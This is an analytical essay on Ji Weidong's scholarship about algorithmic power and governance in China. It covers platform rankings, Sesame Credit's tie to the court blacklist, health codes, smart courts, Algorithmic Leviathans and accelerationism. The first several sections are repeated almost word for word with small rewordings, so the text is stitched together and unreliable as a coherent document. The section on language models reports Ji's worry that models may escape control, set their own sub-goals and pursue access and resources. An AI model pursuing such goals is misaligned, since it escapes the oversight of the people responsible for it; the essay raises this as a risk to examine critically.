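# Ji Weidong on algorithmic power and algorithmic governance

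## Who Ji Weidong is and why algorithms became a question of power in Chinese law

Ji Weidong (季卫东) is a Chinese legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works on the sociology of law, comparative law and digital law. Much of his recent writing concerns algorithmic power, the ability to steer or decide what people do through automated ranking, scoring, recommendation or decision. Companies hold some of this power through platforms, the online services where users trade, communicate or look for information under the company's rules. Governments hold some of it too, for instance when officials use software to sort citizens by risk. Algorithmic governance means governing people in this way. It differs from algorithm regulation, the rules governments write for the algorithms themselves. China has had such rules for recommendation algorithms since 2022. Ji asks what happens to the rule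 of law when code settles matters that legislators, officials and judges used to settle.

### Career and writings

Ji graduated in law from Peking University in 1983 and then studied in Japan, where he received a doctorate from Kyoto University in 1993. He was a professor at Kobe University from 1996 to 2008 and then dean of the law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University until 2018. His current posts include senior university professor, president of the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies and director of the Center for AI Governance and Law, according to the university's profile page, *季卫东* (2021), whose book list now runs to 2025. He also chairs the computational law association of the China Computer Federation and advises the expert committee for Shanghai's national AI pilot zone.

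Procedure interested him well before AI did. *The Significance of Legal Procedures* came out in 2004, and the most recent book on the university's list is *Procedure and Argumentation: The Essence of Modern Rule of Law* (2025). His main writings on digital law, with the question behind each, are these:

- 2019: Ji, in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argument in the age of AI"). Can software help judges reason without squeezing out the argument between the parties?
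- 2020: "Epidemic surveillance". How does the monitoring of an epidemic look when one compares legal systems?
- October 2020: Ji, in *為了二十一世紀的制度範式創新* ("For an innovation in the institutional paradigm of the twenty-first century"). What becomes of two opposed ideas of the rule of law once states govern through data?
- 2021: "The frontiers of computational jurisprudence". How far does the new field of computational law reach?
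- 2023: "Exploring the significance of legal procedures in the digital age". What can fair procedure do against "algorithmic dictatorship" in agencies that try to prevent risks?
- 2023: *The Order of the Metaverse*. What legal order suits virtual people and crypto-assets?
- January 2025: Ji, in *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*. What is left of state sovereignty beside giant platforms, blockchains and large AI models? (This is where he writes of an "Algorithmic Leviathan" and proposes legal and technical due process to restrain it.)
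- June 2026: Ji, in *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"). What kind of state do the people have in mind who want technology to advance as fast as possible?

### What a ranking does, and why it binds

A recommendation algorithm estimates what a user will click, watch or buy, usually from what that user and similar users did before, and shows them the items with the highest estimates. A ranking algorithm orders items by some measure of relevance or importance. A scoring algorithm reduces a record about a person to a number, grade or colour. Someone has to choose what each algorithm measures and how much each measurement counts, and those choices can change the result considerably even when the data stay the same.

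A small calculation in Ji's 2019 article illustrates this with six items, A to F. A and B are each linked only to C. C is also linked to D and E, which are linked to each other and to F. Ranking the items by number of links puts C first with four, followed by D and E with three each, F with two, and A and B with one each. Another method gives more weight to links with well-connected items. Each item's new score is the sum of its neighbours' old scores, and the calculation repeats until the proportions settle. After one round, C has 8 points (1 + 1 + 3 + 3), while D and E have 9 each (4 + 3 + 2).

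Ji's table of final results therefore puts C third, at 0.89 against 1.00 for D and E. But 0.89 is 8 divided by 9, the result of the first round, and completing the calculation leaves C, D and E level. Either way, C has lost its sole lead even though none of the links have changed. Google's PageRank, which Ji cites, applies a similar principle to web pages and hyperlinks. Ji's six items are legal arguments, and he wants to know how much weight each deserves. If they were shops on a platform, an engineer's choice between two defensible formulas would decide whether shop C stood alone at the top, and the shopkeeper would probably never know.

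A ranking can have power over shops without any legal command, because most people choose from what they see. No statute obliges a customer to pick the first shop on the page, and a shop that drops to page five has broken no rule and received no penalty. Scores and labels are often harder to escape because someone else has already committed to acting on them, such as a bank that lends only above a certain score or a guard who admits only people with a green health code. Liang and Liu (2024), in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* (a study of how the public perceives algorithmic risk), analysed 9,328 posts about a case in which depositors of rural banks in Henan received red codes, and found the mood distinctly negative.

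*解蔽数智时代的算法权力及其抽象统治* ("Unveiling algorithmic power and its abstract domination"), a 2025 article, traces algorithmic domination to the logic of capital and describes it as generally indirect, operating under a false formal freedom. It distinguishes people who identify with the system without noticing, people who comply as a rational compromise, and people who resist. I think those who compromise matter more for the legal question than those who don't notice. A seller who understands how a platform ranks shops may still have to obey the ranking, so information alone would not free that seller.

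## Who Ji Weidong is and why algorithms became a question of power in Chinese law

Ji Weidong (季卫东) is a Chinese legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works on the sociology of law, comparative law and digital law. Much of his recent writing concerns algorithmic power, the ability to steer or decide what people do through automated ranking, scoring, recommendations or decisions. Companies hold some of this power through platforms, the online services where users trade, communicate or look for information under the company's rules. Governments hold some too, for instance when officials use software to sort citizens by risk. Algorithmic governance means governing people in this way. It differs from algorithm regulation, the rules that governments write for the algorithms themselves, which China has had for recommendation algorithms since 2022. Ji asks what happens to the rule of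 law when code settles matters that legislators, officials and judges used to settle.

### Career and writings

Ji graduated in law from Peking University in 1983 and received a doctorate from Kyoto University in Japan in 1993. He was a professor at Kobe University from 1996 to 2008 and then dean of the law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University until 2018. The university's profile page, *季卫东* (2021), whose book list now runs to 2025, includes among his current posts senior university professor, president of the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies and director of the Center for AI Governance and Law. He also chairs the computational law association of the China Computer Federation and advises the expert committee for Shanghai's national AI pilot zone.

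Procedure interested him well before AI did. *The Significance of Legal Procedures* came out in 2004, and the most recent book on the university's list is *Procedure and Argumentation: The Essence of Modern Rule of Law* (2025). His main writings on digital law, with the question behind each, are these:

- 2019: *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argument in the age of AI"). Can software help judges reason without squeezing out the argument between the parties?
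- 2020: "Epidemic surveillance". How does the monitoring of an epidemic look when one compares legal systems?
- October 2020: *為了二十一世紀的制度範式創新* ("For an innovation in the institutional paradigm of the twenty-first century"). What becomes of two opposed ideas of the rule of law once states govern through data?
- 2021: "The frontiers of computational jurisprudence". How far does the new field of computational law reach?
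- 2023: "Exploring the significance of legal procedures in the digital age". What can fair procedure do against "algorithmic dictatorship" in agencies that try to prevent risks?
- 2023: *The Order of the Metaverse*. What legal order suits virtual people and crypto-assets?
- January 2025: *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*. What is left of state sovereignty beside giant platforms, blockchains and large AI models? (Here Ji writes of an "Algorithmic Leviathan", after Hobbes's image of the all-powerful state, and proposes legal and technical due process to restrain it.)
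- June 2026: *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"). What kind of state do people have in mind who want technology to advance as fast as possible?

### What a ranking does, and why it binds

A recommendation algorithm estimates what a user will click, watch or buy, usually from what that user and similar users did before, and shows them the items with the highest estimates. A ranking algorithm orders items by some measure of relevance or importance. A scoring algorithm reduces a record about a person to a number, a grade or a colour. Somebody had to choose what each algorithm measures and how much each measurement counts, and those choices can change the result considerably even when the data stay the same.

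A small calculation in Ji's 2019 article illustrates this. It ranks six items, A to F. A and B link only to C. C also links to D and E, which link to each other and to F. Ranked by number of links, C comes first with four, followed by D and E with three each, F with two, and A and B with one each. Another method gives more weight to links with well-connected items. Starting from the link counts, each item's new score is the sum of its neighbours' old scores, and the calculation repeats until the proportions settle. After one round, C has 8 points (1 + 1 + 3 + 3), while D and E have 9 each (4 + 3 + 2).

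Ji's table of final results therefore puts C third, at 0.89 against 1.00 for D and E. But 0.89 (8 divided by 9) is the result of the first round, and completing the calculation leaves C, D and E level. Either way, C has lost its sole lead although no link has changed. Ji's six items are legal arguments, and he wants to know how much weight each deserves. If they were shops on a platform, an engineer's choice between two defensible formulas would decide whether shop C ranked alone at the top, and the shopkeeper would probably never know about that choice.

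The ranking has force without a legal command because most people choose from what they see. No statute obliges a customer to pick the first shop on the page, and a shop that drops to page five has broken no rule and received no penalty. Scores and labels often have more force because someone has agreed in advance to act on them, such as a bank that lends only above a certain score or a guard who admits only people with a green health code. Liang and Liu (2024), in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* (a study of how the public perceives algorithmic risk), analysed 9,328 posts about one such case, in which depositors of rural banks in Henan received red codes, and found the mood distinctly negative.

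*解蔽数智时代的算法权力及其抽象统治* ("Unveiling algorithmic power and its abstract domination"), a 2025 article, traces the problem to the logic of capital and describes the general condition as indirect domination under a false formal freedom. It argues that some people identify with the system without noticing, others comply as a rational compromise, and others resist. Those who comply as a compromise are a difficult case for a lawyer, because more information may not free them. A seller who understands exactly how a platform ranks shops, for example, may still have to obey the ranking.

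The legal scholars Sun Xiaoxia and Yang Xiao hold in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law* (2024) that an algorithm is merely a technique until somebody applies it to relations between people, so not every algorithm is a form of power. A routine that sorts files does not concern lawyers until an employer uses it to sort job applicants.

Ji came to the problem through the courts. Judges and court administrators bring in AI so that similar cases get similar results and parties can predict the outcome. But Ji argues that the more of the reasoning the software fixes in advance, the less room the parties have to argue and the judge has to use discretion. Software meant to keep the judge's subjective preferences out of the verdict may also keep out legal argument. The algorithm then becomes a black box, meaning that the people it affects cannot see or understand the reasons for its results,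 and the attempt to make trials completely objective leads to the opposite extreme. Ji calls this the paradox of algorithmic dictatorship and refers readers to the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Chinese scholar Gao Qiqi on it.

He also had technical doubts. Legal software in 2019 lacked common sense and could not process the meaning of words, and the data from Chinese courts were so poor and inconsistent that a system might repeat old mistakes. He concluded that AI could only assist judges with limited tasks. The doubts about common sense predate large language models, and Ji wrote in 2026 that AI has improved far faster than Moore's law since ChatGPT. But the paradox does not depend on weak software. If anything, better software strengthens it, because judges have less patience for argument when the program is usually right.

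### Two ideas of the rule of law

The 2020 essay, which Ji wrote for the thirtieth anniversary of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), widens the question from courts to states. Everyone seemed to be invoking law that year, but with different meanings. Donald Trump answered the Black Lives Matter protests with "law and order", and the Chinese government promised to bring epidemic control within the rule of law, which in practice meant digital monitoring and compulsory quarantine.

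Ji distinguishes two models. In the modern Western one, about three hundred years old, law exists to protect individual freedom and therefore has to limit the state. Rules lay down rights and duties in advance, and independent courts apply them through fair procedures and give full reasons for their decisions. Enforcement starts with citizens. A citizen who sues over an injury is pursuing a private interest, but the lawsuit and the lawyer's work on it also serve as a check on whether officials have kept to the law.

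The other model comes from the Chinese Legalists, ancient thinkers who wanted rulers to govern through strict law. In this model, the state limits the powers within society by holding down the strong, supporting the weak and hearing grievances. Officials explain what the rules mean, and layers of administrative supervisors watch from the top down for violations. Ji also describes the model's problems: supervisory bodies multiply, their costs rise and the supervisors acquire too much discretion. Rulers so burdened hand minor cases back to society, rely on mediation, and justify judgments by the consent of the parties and the approval of the community.

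These are opposites in who watches whom, but Ji claims that digital governance is drawing them together. He starts with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which states everywhere put more weight on security and began to think of law as a means of prevention. Police in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles combined cameras, location records and AI predictions to act before a crime took place. Chinese police began using 5G networks for investigations and manhunts. Ji sees preventive policing as an updated version of labelling, in which authorities mark someone as deviant and then treat them accordingly, and he thinks it encourages a presumption of guilt. The pandemic then spread tracking and health codes into ordinary life. In his account, a legal order that rests on automatic monitoring is emerging in both places, a "machine bureaucracy" with algorithms that are hard to explain.

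The claim is plausible, but the support for it is thin. Ji gives examples but no data, and he takes them from policing and epidemic control, where governments of every kind claim their widest powers. The examples show convergence in techniques and some emergency measures, but American and Chinese courts could remain as different as before. Even so, techniques can do more damage to one model than to the other. The Western model needs injured people to sue, and somebody who does not know that a program flagged them, or why, has little to sue about. Under the Legalist model, the state has every reason to rein in a powerful company but much less reason to accept the same restraint on its own systems, a gap Ji does not spell out in 2020.

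By 2026 Ji was describing influence in the other direction. His essay on accelerationism discusses the British philosopher Nick Land and the American blogger and software engineer Curtis Yarvin, who want to run the state like a company, with market signals, technical systems and even AI algorithms guiding decisions in place of popular will. Both admire the authoritarian development of Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. Ji finds that the second Trump administration has put some of this programme into practice. His evidence again consists mostly of who admires whom and a few conspicuous measures, such as the mass dismissals of civil servants. It is still relevant to convergence, because a British and an American thinker are openly choosing Asian models without an emergency to justify the choice.

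### The Chinese debate since 2018

Other scholars started the Chinese legal debate on algorithmic power, which Sun and Xiao date to 2018 without citing Ji. The date is approximate, because the article they give for it, on transparency in "smart media", appeared in a publishing journal rather than a law journal. Media scholars had written about power and digital television in 1999 and about "digital power" in 2010, while lawyers still understood power as state power. Sun and Xiao single out two legal scholars, Zheng Ge, who published "The Law of Algorithms and the Algorithm of Law" in 2018, and Zhang Linghan, who published an article on the rise, alienation and legal regulation of algorithmic power in 2019. Both argued that intelligent algorithms require new protections of rights. CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic journals, has since added more than fifty articles on the subject,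 most of them about black boxes, discrimination, privacy and procedural justice.

Others made larger claims at the same time. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet"), Ma Changshan (2018) saw a structural shift in the relation between power and rights, and expected new conceptions of justice to form around data, code and algorithms. Yu Chengfeng (2018) went furthest, in *法律的“死亡”* ("The 'death' of law"). Yu argues that law's special function is to keep expectations stable by not learning from violations, so a rule against theft stays in force however many thefts occur. Machine learning instead adjusts to whatever happens. If algorithms took over the work of law, nobody would insist on what ought to happen when events turned out otherwise.

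In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (a critique of "anti-intellectual" tendencies in AI law), Liu Yanhong (2019) complained that scholars were joining "AI" to "law" at random and producing academic bubbles, encouraged by the signal from the government's AI development plan. Liu wrote that AI had not challenged any basic legal doctrine and that the only real difficulty was how to apply existing knowledge to new settings. This objection has some force where the state uses algorithms, because administrative law already binds an agency that decides by software, at least on paper. It works less well against company algorithms, because it is hard to describe what a platform does to a shop when it changes the ranking if the law reserves the word "power" for the state. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), which appeared alongside Ji's essay on accelerationism, makes a related complaint about legislation.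 It argues that lawmakers who start from a list of risks treat AI as one uniform thing and overlook differences in capability and use.

Ji's work in these years developed much as the field did. *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓*, Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang's (2024) review of Chinese research on digital law from 2018 to 2023, describes a first phase about smart courts and a second about privacy, platforms and algorithms. Ji published on judicial power in the age of AI in 2018 and on legal argument in 2019 before turning to surveillance, administration and sovereignty. In this later work he kept the concern with argument and procedure from his writing on the courts.

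Hao Zhibin (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制* (on the risks of algorithmic administration), points out that Chinese scholars disagree over how to define algorithmic power. Some of them hold that the algorithm simply is power. Sun and Xiao prefer the term "digital power", because inspecting an algorithm would not reveal the power exercised in deciding to put cameras on a particular street corner. They divide digital power into private power, held by companies, and public power, held by the state. Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (2026), in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* ("The 'third realm' character of digital power"), reject this division. They argue that it reduces digital power to old forms of power with new equipment, and they place digital power in a third realm outside both the private and the public.

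## How platforms, the state and AI models hold algorithmic power

In *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, Ji asks who has taken power from the state since the 1990s and how the state has won some of it back. He starts from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described how people escape a war of all against all by handing their powers to one ruler or assembly, creating the state he called Leviathan. The people make this agreement with one another, not with the ruler, so the ruler cannot break it. Europeans later restrained the state with bills of rights and the separation of powers. China encountered the Western rule of law together with unequal treaties and foreigners' exemption from Chinese courts. Ji thinks this is why the wish to defend sovereignty in China still competes with the wish to restrain it.

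### Platforms and the Sesame agreement

Ji begins his account of US platforms with the legal privilege granted by Section 230, a 1996 law that freed online services from most liability for what their users post. A copyright law soon gave similar protection to search engines and storage services. Because hosting other people's material was legally safe, companies could let everybody post, and this activity produced data. By 2004 the publisher Tim O'Reilly was promoting "Web 2.0", in which users write as well as read and companies study their habits to tailor what they offer. Companies then found that they could also govern users through code and technical standards. Having started as intermediaries for information, they came to manage communities under their own rules.

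Ji likens such platforms' exemption to sovereign immunity, which protects a state from lawsuits, and so calls them "quasi-sovereign" and compares them to the East India Company. The analogy with immunity is loose, because Section 230 covers claims over what other people said, while sovereign immunity covers the state's own acts. Congress can also repeal Section 230 at any time. The East India Company is a better comparison because it ruled under a charter from the Crown, so its power was delegated, though Ji doesn't give this reason.

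Delegation also better describes what happened in China. Liu Quan (2020), in *网络平台的公共性及其实现* ("The public character of online platforms"), notes that the E-Commerce Law of 2019 requires platforms to check sellers' identities, deal with illegal trading and maintain credit ratings. In Liu's view, these duties in effect give platforms great power. Chinese platforms therefore gained some of their room to act from extensive legal duties, unlike American platforms, which gained it because the law required little of them.

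Ji's main Chinese example, Sesame Credit, fits the pattern of delegation. Sesame is a scoring service in the Alibaba group, linked to the payment app Alipay, and its scores affect whether people can rent a car, book a hotel or buy insurance. The Supreme People's Court had trouble enforcing judgments. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors* cites a judge who put the number of judgments that debtors had not satisfied at 3.4 million for 2013 and 4.8 million two years later. The court had published a blacklist of defaulters since 2013, and banks and transport authorities already used it. Sesame was the first internet company to do so, according to Meng and Cao's *Justice comes to virtual world* (2015). Sesame connected its system to the list, which had more than 700,000 names at the end of 2014. A listed debtor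 lost points and could no longer buy expensive goods on Alibaba's shopping sites.

China Daily's *Credibility system helps execution of court decisions* (2016) dates the cooperation between the court and Sesame from 24 July 2015. By 17 December, they had blocked purchases or loans 130,000 times and 5,300 debtors had paid, more than 1,500 of them after three or four years of default. The newspaper attributes the payments to the blocks. But the court had also announced a ban on bullet-train travel for debtors in the same week of July, as Caixin reported in *Bullet Trains Off-Limits to People Failing to Make Court-Ordered Payments* (2015), so these figures can't show which measure led debtors to pay. Even if the blocks prompted every payment, 5,300 is under one per cent of the number of debtors on the list at the end of 2014.

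The court decided who owed money and who went on the list, and blocking a listed person required only a lookup, not a prediction. Sesame extended the sanction to everyday purchases that no bailiff could have monitored. It also prolonged its private sanction by keeping the rating on record for five years after the debtor had paid. This supports Ji's claim that platforms have changed how a society imposes sanctions. It is weaker support for the view that platforms rival the state, because here a court was using a company's tools. In 2016 the court made a joint-punishment agreement with 43 other central institutions, which made Sesame one partner among many. When Beijing acted against the large platforms in 2020, as Ji recounts, they gave way.

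### Whether this power is public or private

Liu classes platform power as private power, using the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the chance to carry out one's will in a social relationship even against resistance. Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, makes rules, punishes sellers in more than ten ways (from a warning or a lower search position to closing the shop) and has juries of users settle disputes. Liu nevertheless rejects the comparison with a small government and the idea that users sign a social contract by ticking the box to accept its terms. Liu argues that users made a commercial agreement, that nobody claims they are the source of the platform's sovereignty, and that not every platform is a monopoly.

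Private law nevertheless protects these users badly, as Liu shows with court cases. A game company banned a player permanently without warning, and the court found nothing wrong because the contract had not promised a warning. Tmall, another Alibaba marketplace, refused to renew a shop's place, and the court declined to judge whether its criteria were reasonable. In a case against Taobao, the judges left it to users to decide whether the rules were reasonable. Liu wants courts to borrow standards from public law, such as notice, reasons, a chance to reply and proportionate penalties.

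Calling a platform "quasi-sovereign" makes it a rival that the state will want to subdue, which does not help a shopkeeper whose account Taobao has frozen. Liu's term, "private power", focuses attention on the shopkeeper's claim in court. Liu also warns against the government controlling platforms that in turn control users, an arrangement the Sesame agreement came close to.

Leaving a platform is rarely a practical way to escape its power. In *平台制度体系中私权嵌入的惯性及其合法性辨析* (on private power in platform institutions), Chen Long and Chen Ze (2026) write that users are locked in because other users are on the platform, rivals lack the data to compete, and outsiders cannot see into the system well enough to intervene. They suggest that users should still move between platforms and reverse-engineer them, but this puts most of the burden on the people who are locked in.

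Zhou and Huang name Liu's article as a typical case of the public–private thinking they reject. They argue that asking whether the holder of digital power is public or private assumes there is a definite holder, whereas this power arises from data, code and algorithms running together. In their example, a face-recognition gate at a housing estate restricts owners who are behind with their property fees. In their view, the system itself exercises the power, rather than the government or the property company. They take the term "third realm" from the historian Philip Huang, who used it for the space between village mediation and the formal courts where most people in Qing China dealt with the state.

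The gate is a poor example for Zhou and Huang's case, because people connected it to the fee accounts and can disconnect it. If the law treated the system as the holder of the power, the property company could blame the system. Zhou and Huang are more convincing when they say that platforms do public work as private companies and so avoid the limits of public law, but Liu says this too. They concede that their category of "intermediate power" is descriptive and does not yet change anybody's rights or duties. The tests they propose for it, such as due process, proportionality and equal treatment, are largely the ones Liu had already taken from public law. A lawyer with a client would find Liu's position easier to use and would lose little by adopting it.

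### Bots on the blockchain

Ji warns that if states and platforms join forces, they will form an "Algorithmic Leviathan" that leaves individuals very little choice. He looks to blockchain for a solution. It is a shared ledger that many computers keep consistent, which lets people trade without a bank or platform in the middle. People who hold their own data and digital identity would regain a kind of individual sovereignty.

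He then describes how a few people can take this over, using the example of blockchain games in which players compete for digital resources. Most of these games forbid bots, programs that play on their owner's behalf. Where the rules allow them, some people install bots on many computers and manage them together until they dominate the game's resources. If an ordinary player has four hours a day and a bot owner runs 100 machines around the clock, the owner gets 2,400 hours of play a day to the player's four. The owner gains this advantage without any company's favour, because the rules treat every account alike and so give power to whoever has the most accounts. To prevent this, somebody would have to check that each account belongs to a different person and expel the cheats, but blockchain's supporters hoped to do without that kind of intermediary. Ji does not discuss this difficulty.

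Ji calls the bot owners "privatised Algorithmic Leviathans" and then turns to American politics. He writes that campaigns have used machine learning to simulate and predict presidential elections since 2012, and that AI and bots are "said to" have influenced the 2020 result. He expects a power of this kind to end up dominating democratic politics. He gives no source for any of this. His prediction could still come true, but the games are not evidence for it. Game bots gather assets for their owners, and campaign bots can't gather votes that way because they have to persuade people or keep them from voting.

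### Language models and designed control

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Ji's explanation of why they may escape control starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can say. Programmers therefore cannot write down rules for everything a competent speaker does. A neural network learns without such rules by repeatedly comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting its internal weights to reduce the error. When researchers made the networks much larger, predictions improved dramatically, and designers no longer had to choose which features of the data mattered. (The English text says "AI solitaire predictions", most likely a mistranslation of *jielong*, a word-chain game to which Chinese writers compare next-word prediction.) Ji concludes that the model now shapes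 itself, sets its own sub-goals and may develop values far from human ones.

The danger Ji describes may be real, but it doesn't follow from the way networks learn features. Developers who stop choosing features still choose what the training rewards, and a model that works out for itself which patterns predict the next word has not chosen a goal by doing so. Ji would need a further argument, for instance that a system working on a long task will seek access and resources because these help with almost any task. He seems to have something like this in mind, since he uses the word "sub-goals".

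A less dramatic risk on his list is more convincing. A chat service learns more about its users than a search engine does, and its operator can steer the conversation against users' interests. In that case the operator holds the power, and Liu's standards for platforms would apply to it with little change.

Ji also presents the models as challengers of the state, but his Chinese evidence suggests that they are unlikely to overthrow it soon, because they depend on it for computing power and standards. He counts 79 Chinese models in May 2023 and 238 that October, and compares the rush to Hobbes's war of all against all. In response, the science ministry set up a consortium in April 2023 to link the country's supercomputing centres, and in July a national standards body gave Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and others a part in writing standards for large models. The state was to promote general models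 while leading companies built specialised ones for industry. Ji himself says that this strengthens the centre.

### The state's own algorithms

Ji uses "digital sovereignty" to mean both a state's defence against losing control of digital space and the state itself taking digital form. He writes most strongly about the second, saying that China has found a path to modernisation that uses information technology to make administration more efficient and to govern everything without coercion. Miao's *Rule by Algorithm* (2026) uses two case studies to examine algorithms as social control in China. It starts from a similar attraction, that algorithms can regulate behaviour, carry out policy and manage officials faster and more cheaply than law, and without the political risks.

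Ji's main example is the epidemic of 2020 to 2022, when authorities gave people red health codes or sent pop-up notices to their phones forbidding them to leave. Ji writes that the state thereby "electronically shackled" them. In his 2020 essay he had already observed that in many provinces the codes had gone beyond their original purpose and intended duration and become a permanent digital identity system tied to online government services. He made that judgement while the controls were still in force, and his later article does not discuss what happened to the codes after the controls ended.

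Ji draws on two theorists of surveillance to explain why people accept such systems. The French philosopher Michel Foucault treated the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison, as a general model of power. Its inmates never know whether a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always were. Such power works through observation, recording and calculation, and seldom needs force. Ji adds that citizens become transparent under an algorithm that stays opaque. The sociologist David Lyon studies how people take part in surveillance. They count their own steps and measure their own blood pressure, while companies track their purchases and the police predict crimes, until the watchers and the watched are accomplices. Fear of infection made people even more tolerant of surveillance.

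These theories explain why somebody installs the app but explain much less of what happens when the code turns red, because a guard can refuse entry regardless of the person's habits or consent. Ji's own list of measures includes "hard quarantine" and house-to-house disinfection, which are hard to reconcile with governing without coercion.

Ji also sees a movement in the opposite direction. During Shanghai's 2022 lockdown, residents organised themselves. "Heads of the delegation" (*tuanzhang*, the leaders of group purchases) arranged supplies of daily necessities, and "heads of the building" organised nucleic acid tests. Ji concludes that sovereignty was reviving and retreating at once. The purchasing groups partly support this, since neighbours were doing something the authorities had failed to do well. The heads of the buildings are weaker evidence, because they were organising tests that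 the state demanded. Blockchain, which Ji recommends as a counterweight to the alliance of state and platforms, also needs the state's permission. In 2016, a white paper from the city of Guiyang proposed a "sovereign blockchain", which keeps the shared ledger but subjects it to the state's will and supervision.

### Technology leaders in Washington

By June 2026 Ji was considering an alliance between companies and the state in which the companies might have more power. Much of his essay on accelerationism reports other people's views. Land and Yarvin, for example, want algorithms to replace public opinion. Land quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who no longer believes that freedom and democracy are compatible. Land prefers "exit" (leaving without a word) to "voice" (protest and democratic argument). Ji also cites press reports that these ideas now influence Donald Trump and his aides, and that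 Vice President J. D. Vance has praised Yarvin's and Thiel's thinking.

Ji himself writes that accelerationism formally entered the White House in January 2025 and that the United States now plainly looks like a digital empire with "tech tyrants". He is more cautious about "Broligarchy", a popular American word for male technology leaders who merge with state power. He applies it to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella, the heads of leading AI companies and laboratories, and ends the essay by asking whether it marks a "Washington Consensus 2.0".

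The evidence shows access and sympathy more than a merger. Ji cites a bill the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but he doesn't mention that the Senate removed that clause. He also cites the State Department's dismissal of more than 1,300 employees. The dismissals bypassed democratic procedure, but people ordered them, and Ji names no decision in which an algorithm replaced the voters. One of his footnotes is evidence against a merger. After Anthropic, Amodei's company, released its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the model's skill at finding software flaws alarmed American officials, who began to intervene.

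### One name for three kinds of power

"Algorithmic Leviathan" thus stands for a state that governs through code, a state allied with platforms, and private people with many bots. Hobbes's image suits only the first well, because his Leviathan is a single power that ends the war of all against all. Bot owners, however, compete with one another, and Ji himself describes language models as fighting such a war. The image may be too mild even for the state, since *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that algorithmic governance resembles Hobbes's scheme but suppresses contestation more.

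Ji's remedy throughout is to combine legal due process with "technical due process", meaning procedures that control who writes code, how they justify it beforehand and how others correct it afterwards. A person with a red code could use this remedy because the decision is about a named individual, who can receive notice and reasons and then appeal, provided that somebody is willing to rule against the state.

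A player who loses resources to a bot owner has no decision to appeal. A limit on accounts per person would help more than a hearing and could count as part of technical due process, but it is unclear who would impose it on a blockchain without an operator.

An alliance also lets the company and the court pass complaints to each other. If a debtor on Sesame's blocked list disputes the debt, the listing or the lost points, the company can answer that it only applied the court's list, and the court can answer that the company is responsible for the score. If the debtor objects to the arrangement itself, the complaint goes to a court system whose highest court is a party to that arrangement.

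## Transparency, fairness and procedure as limits on algorithms

The health code system recorded where people had been, but they could see very little of how it assigned a red code. Ji had described this imbalance before the epidemic, in a 2019 article that identifies a fundamental contradiction of the AI age between the "transparent society" and the "black-box algorithm." In *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, Ji connects both to the demand for data. AI systems improve by taking in more data, so their operators keep pushing past the barriers around personal information. As the systems learn from that data, it becomes harder for anyone to follow what they do.

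Ji adds that a black box makes power harder to hold to account and encourages officials to shift the blame. If an official refuses a licence by passing on a score instead of giving reasons, the applicant has little to challenge and the official can blame the software. Wang Xixin (2025), in *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* (on how digital administration redistributes official powers), writes that as agencies build their systems with private companies, the power to make public decisions shifts towards those companies and nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

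Making algorithms transparent would solve only part of the problem, since Sesame's list of debtors was easy to understand but it was still unclear who was responsible for it.

### Argument in the smart courts

Chinese "smart courts" use software for much of their work, from filing to searching for similar cases. Ji says they became popular because judges had abused their discretion, some were corrupt, and a public that had lost confidence in human judgement hoped computers would be more neutral. He thinks this hope was partly justified, because software applies its rules rigidly and a system that runs through the whole procedure gives outsiders fewer chances to interfere.

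One of his examples is HYPO, an American program that compares cases. It searches earlier cases for the same disputed points and can give some similarities more weight than others. If a court requires judges to explain any sentence far outside the range for similar cases, it becomes harder for a judge to give one in return for a bribe.

That restraint works only if the people watching the judge are more honest than the judge. Fan Chuanming (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("Judges under observation"), finds that court supervisors used to check a case before and after the trial but can now follow it throughout, because every step leaves a trace. Fan compares the judges' position to the Panopticon, so the imbalance Ji describes between citizens and algorithms now affects judges too. Fan also warns that standard procedures, standard criteria for judgments and pressure from appraisals can produce uniformity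 in form only.

Ji himself worries about legal argument, which he distinguishes from legal interpretation. In the traditional view, interpretation means applying a rule to the facts to deduce the answer. Argument is the exchange between people who disagree. Ji takes four features of it from the Japanese philosopher Inoue Tatsuo: people justify only the claims in dispute, they justify them only to those who object, the objectors must give reasons too, and both sides may appeal to shared ideas. On this account, a judgment has authority when nobody has any objections left.

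A program that matches a case to past results can produce the usual outcome without any of this. It can also settle the disputed question before the parties can argue it. Like cases still differ in some respects, and the parties often disagree about which similarities and differences matter. If the designer has already chosen the features for comparison, a lawyer who thinks another feature is decisive has no one to make that argument to.

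Ji says little about discrimination. He warns that court AI may encourage it, but he names no group that has suffered from it. He comes closest to explaining the problem when he says that statistics can correct a bias in one case while preserving a bias in the whole system. As a hypothetical example, suppose courts have usually sentenced migrant workers to twelve months for a theft and local residents to ten months for the same theft. Software that flags unusual sentences, and treats residence as a relevant feature, would flag a judge who fairly gave a migrant ten months.

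### Putting numbers on values

Ji's first two remedies are to have legal experts help train and supervise the systems, and to have designers leave room for interpretation and argument. For the second, he sketches a protocol based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, with separate places for the claim, facts, grounds, proof and rebuttal. The parties can assert, concede, deny or withdraw, and rules allocate turns to speak and the burden of proof. This is the most attractive idea in the article, because such software would organise a dispute without deciding it.

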